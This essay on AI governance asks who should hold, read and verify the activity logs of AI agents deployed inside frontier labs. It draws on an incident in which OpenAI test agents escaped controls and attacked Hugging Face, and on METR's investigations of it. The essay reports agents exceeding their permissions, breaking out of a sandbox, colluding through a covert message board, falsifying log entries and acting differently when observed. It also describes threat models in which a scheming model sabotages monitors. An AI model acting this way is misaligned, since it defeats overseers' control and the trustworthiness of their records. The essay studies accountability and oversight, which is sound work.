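# Who Should Hold the Records of What AI Systems Do Inside the Labs That Build Them

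## What the records contain, and what it means to hold them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use those models inside the company. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI models write software, run experiments and help build the next models. Researchers call this internal deployment, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. Agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser, do much of this work. Their steps leave traces in logs, which are usually the only detailed evidence of what they did. The developer currently writes the logs, stores them and decides who may read them. Researchers and legislators have begun to ask whether one company should have all of those roles, since the logs could show that its models or its managers did something wrong.

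### Why it matters who can see inside

Developers typically use their newest models internally before anyone else can try them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual period at weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, outsiders cannot test the model and may not know it exists.

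The first full treatment of internal deployment came in April 2025 from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defined the term as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and collected the few public examples, such as the six months GPT-4 spent inside OpenAI before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) widened the definition to any model that does privileged work in the company, such as AI research or the upkeep of core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition suits a discussion of records better, because an agent that edits training code can do the same damage whether or not the public can use it too.

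An AI system used inside a lab differs from a chatbot on sale mostly in its permissions. Stix and colleagues imagined a model that reads the company's source code and safety mechanisms, writes the code that trains its successor, and then merges and runs that code itself. They said this was speculation, because no developer had then published what its internal models could access. Kainan and Hershman's *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it. One of the minor incidents in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) involved an agent that found that a resource was missing, logged in to other machines under its user's account, and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees. An agent working for an employee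 seems able to access about as much as the employee can, and sometimes tries to access more. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Stix and colleagues had two worries about where this leads. One is that the model doing the company's research could be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what its developer intended. Such a model could scheme, pursuing its own goals covertly while appearing to cooperate. Given a broad mission and growing permissions, it might hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research, or alter the systems that monitor it. Faster research would make this harder to catch. In their illustrative calculation, AI systems working as researchers raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold. A year's progress then takes six months (9^t = 3 gives t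 = 1/2), which halves the time available to check the work.

Their other worry is that, even if the model does not misbehave, a few people with exclusive control of a very capable system could use it to gain power that nobody outside could see or check, in the extreme case by staging a coup. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from an organisation that tests AI models, had already raised a milder form of this concern, saying that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems. Stix and colleagues add that corporate abuse ordinarily needs human helpers and leaves a paper trail. If agents replace the helpers, the agents' transcripts become the paper trail, and the people with the most to hide may also control those transcripts. The Apollo report recommended "bookkeeping" good enough to support audits,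 and suggested that outside experts or resident inspectors might review it. The companies are meant to carry out these recommendations themselves, so they would presumably still hold the records.

### One run, from instruction to stored transcript

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks an agent to find out why an evaluation job keeps crashing and to fix it. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, opens a session and gives it an identifier. It stores the time, its own version number, the name of the model, the standing instructions the developer gives every agent, and the engineer's request. The model then writes in its reasoning, or chain of thought, that the crash looks like a memory fault, so it should check the job's settings file first. It uses the command line to open the file. The log records the command and its output, which happens to include a password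 for the storage cluster.

Next the agent starts a second agent to search the code base, in a separate session with a pointer to its parent. Meanwhile, the first agent changes two lines of code and runs a test, which fails because the machine has no network access. The first agent then uses the engineer's credentials to log in to another machine that has access, reruns the test there, and reports that the code is fixed and the test passes. The harness sends the transcript, the record of the whole run, to storage. The other machine's log has a new login and the network log has a new connection, but neither log contains the request or the reasoning.

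Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, specify a session log that contains most of those fields and records each prompt, thought, tool call and reply as a numbered, timestamped event. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives a similar list and adds file operations and network requests. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that developers also keep the output of filters and other software around the model, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The term "activity records" covers all of this: transcripts, tool use, permissions, and system and network logs.

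In the example, the engineer reads "fixed", but only the middle of the transcript shows that the agent used a machine nobody had offered it. Whether that was a breach depends on what the agent had permission to do, and permissions are easy to leave out of a log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, treats permissions as a separate category that the agent's identity can't replace. Kainan and Hershman's session log has no dedicated field for permissions, and even the model's name is optional.

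A long log can still be poor evidence, as Wang and colleagues conclude. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that snapshots of an agent's browser may not reveal whether somebody agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They also caution that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the reasoning behind its action. An investigator would therefore want the system and network logs as well as the transcript, because they come from other machines and can contradict it.

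### What developers say they keep

In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed what developers had published and was worried that their internal use of AI was largely unmonitored. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* he asked them, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything troubling. He thought they would probably soon need real-time controls that could intervene while an agent is working.

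OpenAI's account of July 2026 goes some way towards both. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post results only to the workplace chat service Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, which was meant to keep it off the open internet, and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The monitor examines a run as a whole, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something no one would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they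 missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The replay implies that OpenAI had kept a good deal about those episodes, although the company cautions that randomness and imperfect reconstruction can make a rerun go differently. But the account covers only one model, and OpenAI made every judgement in it, including which misses were minor. OpenAI did not say how long it keeps the transcripts, who can delete them, or whether anyone outside the company has read them.

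OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, leaves the company in the same position. The framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", those involving models getting around oversight. OpenAI's own response teams establish the cause and scope of an incident, and OpenAI determines whether it must report the incident.

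### Why the records are sensitive

The records need a custodian because publishing them could do harm. The invented run alone contains a working password and a route from one machine to another. Ezell and colleagues point out that logs can hold account logins and personal information. Inside a developer, the personal information is largely about staff, whose requests to agents include their half-formed ideas and mistakes.

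Transcripts of security work are even riskier to hold. When an agent finds a flaw in widely used software, it leaves a description of the flaw in the log, and that description is as useful to an attacker as to a defender until someone fixes the flaw.

The records also contain trade secrets, and the GitHub episode is a rare example of how useful a small leak can be to competitors. OpenAI's model posted results from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The results included a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The posting revealed one idea from one run, while a developer's full archive would include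 the failed experiments too. The reasoning text is also valuable because a rival could train a model on it and copy some of the skill without doing the research.

Charnock and colleagues add that details of a developer's safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. They propose giving the public summaries, and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details through the secure channels that auditors already use. Ezell and colleagues would likewise put redacted logs in incident reports and keep the complete logs for investigators. Both proposals seem sensible, but if the developer does the summarising and redacting, readers have to trust the company under examination to remove only what is sensitive.

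### The separate powers of a custodian

A custodian is whoever stores the activity records and controls whether anyone can change or delete them. With digital records, one party can be the custodian while another reads them, unlike with a filing cabinet, where the person who has the key usually reads the files too.

| Power | What it allows | Who could have it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
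| Writing | Deciding what enters the record | The provider of a tool that the agent uses |
| Storing | Preserving the files, or losing them | An archive company or a public agency |
| Keeping the key | Making encrypted files readable, or refusing to | A trustee, or two parties with half a key each |
| Reading | Learning what the models did | An outside assessor, an inspector, a court |
| Deleting | Ending the evidence | Nobody, until a fixed date |
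| Publishing | Telling the public | A regulator or an accident investigator |

Writing the records is the hardest of these to move out of the company. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into the agent's own software from logging that intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Built-in logging has direct access to what happens during the run, but it sits inside the harness, which Kainan and Hershman count among the things an agent may be able to influence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that the company running an agent and the provider of a tool could each keep their own record of the same action. But much internal work never touches an outside service, and the developer's machines then write every copy of the record.

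Storage is easier to move to an outside party. An outside archive could keep encrypted transcripts that it cannot read, while the developer keeps the key. The developer could then not destroy the evidence by wiping its own disks, though it could still make the files useless by losing the key. Escrow would prevent this by having a third party hold a copy of the key and release it only on agreed conditions. An access right, the power to read records that someone else stores, is a much smaller change, and the company storing them can weaken it by showing less.

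The power to delete records is often the power to set a retention period. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents with agents, warns that a six-month minimum may expire before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the developer can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more serious. Whoever sets the default decides which slow-moving problems will still have evidence when someone discovers them.

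Developers already divide these powers when they deal with customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required business customers who wanted its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without exposing the customer's data. A developer could similarly keep its own transcripts and send a regulator only the signal. How much the regulator could trust that signal would depend on who wrote and ran the software that computes it.

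### Three tests for any arrangement

Confidentiality means that only people with a legitimate reason can read the records, and that they see only what that reason requires. Security means that neither outsiders nor insiders can steal, alter or destroy the records. Verifiability means that an outsider can check that the records are complete and unaltered without having to trust the custodian. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, keeping a second copy in an outside archive protects against deletion but also creates another place from which the records could be stolen.

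Verifiability requires both integrity and completeness, and integrity is much easier to get. Integrity means that nobody has changed the stored records since they were written. A hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, makes this checkable, because a change to any part of the file changes the fingerprint. An outsider who receives the fingerprint on Tuesday can test the file on Friday without having read it in between. Completeness means that the custodian recorded and kept everything it should have, which no fingerprint can establish. If the developer in the invented run deletes the login to the other machine from the transcript before storing it, the fingerprint will still match the shortened transcript. Kainan and Hershman concede that a valid digital signature likewise shows who produced a statement and that it is intact, but not whether it is true or complete.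 Nor does a signature stop anyone from deleting the file. The other machine's own log might reveal the missing login, provided that the same party has not edited both records.

The developer is the obvious party to guard against. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosing a high degree of autonomy or little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny, which gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to record less.

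An AI agent that can change a developer's logging code or reach the stored logs could remove traces of its own actions. Kainan and Hershman therefore want session logs kept out of the agent's reach. This threat affects the developer as much as any outsider, so even a company sure of its own good faith has a reason to want a copy that its agents cannot access.

Rival firms, criminals and foreign intelligence services might try to steal the records, and an archive covering several developers would be worth more to them than any one company's. The custodian may also be careless or overreach. For example, an agency that receives transcripts to investigate accidents could later search them for something else. Stronger security doesn't protect the records from a custodian who has the key, which is the main argument for giving the files to one party and the key to another.

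## The Hugging Face incident: the developer holds the records and outsiders visit

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI held most of the evidence about how and why. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not released, and around 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

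Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI describes its side in a technical report of 26 August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network started an investigation, which led to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

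OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory in the same way, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Different employees had seen different parts of the evidence and nobody had put them together, so OpenAI did not know everything its own records showed.

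### The second set of records

OpenAI made the connection by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. On 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It said its own investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

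Hugging Face had built its account from the victim's side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with AI agents in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines to avoid sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. A later, much more detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered many of the attacking agents' logs from a hijacked machine elsewhere on the internet that the agents had used as a base, and matched them against its own platform's logs.

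OpenAI could neither edit these records nor decide when to release them. Because of them, the attack was public knowledge before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. METR could also compare them with OpenAI's data. For example, the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account that the agents lost access on 13 July.

But the second record wasn't fully independent. The agents had full control of the hijacked machine, so they could in principle have altered its logs. OpenAI (2026) also said on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem. More importantly, Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems or passed through that machine, so it had almost no record of what happened inside OpenAI.

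Hugging Face also lacked the agents' reasoning, which seems to have led it to the wrong motive, or at least an incomplete one. It inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR read the reasoning and found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of finding each other. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. (OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions online a primary driver, but it also described agents that had had the right flag for days and carried on because of the imagined scorer. An outsider would need the transcripts to decide between these readings, and only OpenAI has them.

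### What the investigators asked for and what they got

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that on 28 July METR called for developers to log such incidents systematically, and for independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst ones or at least review it in depth. The investigators would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

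The next day METR agreed with OpenAI to do a narrower one. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but eventually spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

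The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

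OpenAI added the last question, and the others resemble questions in METR's July post. Several questions from that post are missing: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

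OpenAI set the dates. It explained that it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates are reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out related events before and after it. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 19 July they took administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI.

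Even within those dates, METR saw few records from the first part. OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh installation on 6 July, which cleared the message board. According to its technical report, OpenAI preserved the old installation's storage, but METR saw only one transcript and no board activity from before the replacement. OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing from that period.

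| What METR wanted in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the agreement excluded causes in training |
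| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is defensible, but it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but not test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

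They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves either. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff found and copied it for them. This is the weaker form of access right because the custodian also decides which records are relevant, and in this case those decisions mattered a great deal.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day of the first visit, the full set of 1.2 million board entries. Most of those entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

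OpenAI had selected the transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This is a sensible way to find the main events of an attack, but it doesn't show how much else there is. METR said in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it didn't know how complete the data were. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but offered to go ahead without them if it could describe the limitation clearly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take substantial time to assemble.

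On the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure the gap in the transcripts. The message board was a separate record of the same events, so if the transcripts were complete, one of them should contain the action that wrote each message. The investigators could pick messages at random and look for those actions. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI later found six.

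OpenAI then ran the check on a larger scale, sampling 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of these to the transcripts METR had. The search missed some authors, so the true share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%. The draft METR submitted on 7 August was therefore based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited the team back and prepared a larger set. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the board's folder followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. There were 1,196 of these transcripts, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the team had about 1,300. A simple selection rule like this is much easier for an outsider to assess than a list of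 suspicious signs, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which runs were important.

METR repeated the test with 100 random messages from the same week. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six, it identified a likely author in the set but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a restart of the agent's machine had erased part of the run. One message had no identifiable author. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. With a sample of only 100, the true figure for messages traced to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, but even the low end is a large improvement on 30%.

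This is the best example so far of an outsider testing the completeness of a developer's activity records, and it worked because the agents had left traces in two places. But the test compared the transcripts only with the board. If an agent had attacked Hugging Face without using the board, the selection rule would have missed it and the test would not have revealed the gap, although OpenAI's earlier keyword search might have caught it. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through Artifactory, a figure that METR found plausible but did not check carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

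Agents might have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained enough control to edit or delete entries. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thought significant alteration was unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the days when alteration would have been easiest.

The investigators had OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had. But agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Although all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, it could not rule out subtler changes. METR learned of the falsification only on its third visit, so a report based on the first 285 transcripts would probably have missed it.

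Tamper-evident storage, with fingerprints of the transcripts sent outside OpenAI while the agents were running, would have let METR check the company's assurance itself. It would not have exposed entries that were false from the start.

### Three people and a thousand long transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The three investigators could not read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but for several of the searches they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

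They caught several errors, some of them late. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

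METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also noted that reading about agents colluding might make a model more likely to collude. Still, it considered the review completely infeasible without AI in the time available, which seems right. Any inspection of activity records on this scale will face the same problem, whoever holds them.

Who holds the records affects which model analyzes them. Hugging Face had its own log on its own machines and could choose a model from an unrelated developer. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with OpenAI's model, at a speed that OpenAI controlled and raised tenfold over the three visits. OpenAI also had to switch off safety filters that initially interfered with the analysis. Running a second, openly available model on OpenAI's machines would have been a useful check on the first, without revealing the transcripts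 to a rival company.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not feasibly reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. (The session log proposed by Kainan and Hershman, whose employer JFrog also makes Artifactory, would include them.) The investigators estimated the times by finding steps where an agent saw the time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spacing the other steps evenly in between. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that they could test the method, which was accurate in most cases.

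Errors of this kind matter when investigators need to know who started something. METR found that at least three agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that the others credited with it, but it could not rule out that its timestamps were wrong.

### What OpenAI could remove

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and METR kept the right to state on the cover whether any important redactions remained undescribed. In the published version, METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can therefore tell roughly where important material was removed, but not what it contained.

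The largest restriction was on quoting the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Some limit is understandable, but a paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, especially since the investigators were sometimes unsure what the original meant.

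OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model and how large the agents' budgets were, along with part of a calculation of how complete the records were. METR first estimated that restarts had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the board. It believed the share of activity lost was lower, around 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted METR's reasons. Readers can't check that step, so they have to trust METR. That is still better than having to trust OpenAI, and it may be the most an outside assessor can offer when the underlying records stay secret.

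Besides influencing the text through redaction, OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response. METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few assessors are this candid, but such considerations weaken the arrangement because readers cannot tell which judgement calls they affected.

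### The dispute over the logs

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the traces of the agents that had entered his company's systems, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent a letter asking OpenAI to publish the logs and to answer 23 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Their requests included the models' reasoning traces, or a detailed description of them, and a count of how often internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

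OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report was almost all text and included neither code nor the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's blog post that day included some of the agents' reasoning and messages, but only excerpts the company had picked.

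OpenAI answered the members of Congress on 31 August by referring them to these publications, a conference talk, METR's report, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar (2026) called this insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He wrote that OpenAI had still not released the logs, and that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for public release. He also objected that the dates METR could examine excluded the message boards in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. He listed unanswered questions, including how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation and whether OpenAI had identified everything they did. He gave the company until 15 September to answer in full.

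Casar is right that the investigation could not answer those questions. But publishing the complete logs is a poor remedy because it would give up confidentiality almost entirely. Hugging Face showed that a company can publish much more technical evidence than OpenAI did, but its records contained less that a competitor would want. It would be better for someone with a legal right to the records to read them in private and report on them. The members of Congress had no such right, so they could only ask, and OpenAI could respond with a list of links.

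Other commentators criticized the terms of METR's visit, arguing that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated chooses the period, approves the questions, edits the text and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Some thought METR should have refused those terms, or at least protested more loudly.

Part of METR's answer is that OpenAI widened access each time the investigators showed that the data were inadequate, and ran its own check that confirmed how inadequate they were. METR said that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and that the visit set an excellent precedent. It also worried that harsher treatment would make the next developer less willing to let anyone in. OpenAI had no obligation to admit the investigators, so I think they were right to accept, or at least that the public knows considerably more because they did.

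Still, the worry that developers might be deterred from inviting outsiders is a reason not to depend on invitations. Some of the critics want a federal accident investigator, which would not need an invitation.

The dispute would not have arisen if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it highly fortunate that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because outsiders would otherwise know nothing about the failures inside OpenAI. A second case soon supported this point. In early September, a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026),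 the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki episode, and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. The questions excluded by METR's agreement included whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, which could make disclosure more regular. But outsiders would still need records of their own, like the wiki's edit history, to notice an incident that OpenAI left out.

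## METR's assessments of four developers: an outside body reads the records

A few months before the Hugging Face investigation, which was a response to an emergency, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to show METR how they were using AI internally, whether or not anything had gone wrong. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. It assesses companies rather than particular models awaiting release, which suits internal deployment. It concludes that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

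### What the companies supplied

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought visible. Each also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used AI, how the company monitored that use, and how fast progress was. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately, and METR drew on it for the report.

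Little of this seems to have been activity records. METR could run the models and keep the transcripts, but those were records of its own tests. It depended largely on the companies' accounts of what the models had done in company work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the sources of the incidents it considered: public documents such as system cards, private reports from companies, and METR's own tasks, in which it had seen cheating.

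A company can report only the incidents it has noticed. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in May, the month METR published its assessments, but OpenAI did not work out what they were doing until July. An assessor who asks a developer about incidents therefore learns, at best, what the developer has understood from its records.

### Who decided what the public could read

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but no company had the right to approve the public report. METR therefore controlled the conclusions. It called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit some reports for approval.

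But any company could leave without explanation any time before it approved its information. The four named companies stayed, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left, because the process was designed not to disclose departures.

The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR said that, except where the report notes it, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". But it acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it left these removals unmarked because they didn't change its view of the risk. It pushed back only on redactions that met a relatively high bar. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between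 the companies.

The redaction statement is very useful to a reader who wants to know whether METR's conclusion holds, because METR has put its name to it. It helps much less with other questions, such as how often one particular company's agents had exceeded their permissions. The missing details might have answered that question, but METR had no reason to count them as important.

### From what companies report to what the transcripts contain

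On 14 October 2026, METR proposed an assessment that would start by searching the records for serious misbehaviour by a developer's models across training, evaluation and internal use. The assessor would then test whether the resulting record understates the risk.

The second step matters because a clean record has several possible explanations. The models may be safe, the monitoring may have missed things, or the agents may not yet have been in a situation where misbehaving would have benefited them. Models may also act differently when they think someone is checking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, varied the identity it presented to a model but kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took to be AI lab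 employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

METR's specification has three parts: broad access to internal transcripts, the ability to sample from internal checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and enough computing capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute. With checkpoints, an assessor could take a transcript in which an agent found a stray password and left it alone, rerun the same model from that point a hundred times with small changes, and count how often it used the password. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had locked it away.

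The reading rate sounds absurd until one works out what it is for:

400 million × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 576 billion tokens a day

That is 432 billion words a day, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so matching the specification would take about 3.6 million full-time readers. But agents write a lot. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens, one pass through them would take ten minutes. If OpenAI's whole test had involved 50,000 runs of that length, one pass would take a little over six hours, and a search for twelve kinds of behaviour might need twelve passes.

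At that speed, an assessor could read every transcript, so nobody would have to choose which ones were relevant. That would avoid the kind of gap that OpenAI's first selection left in the Hugging Face case.

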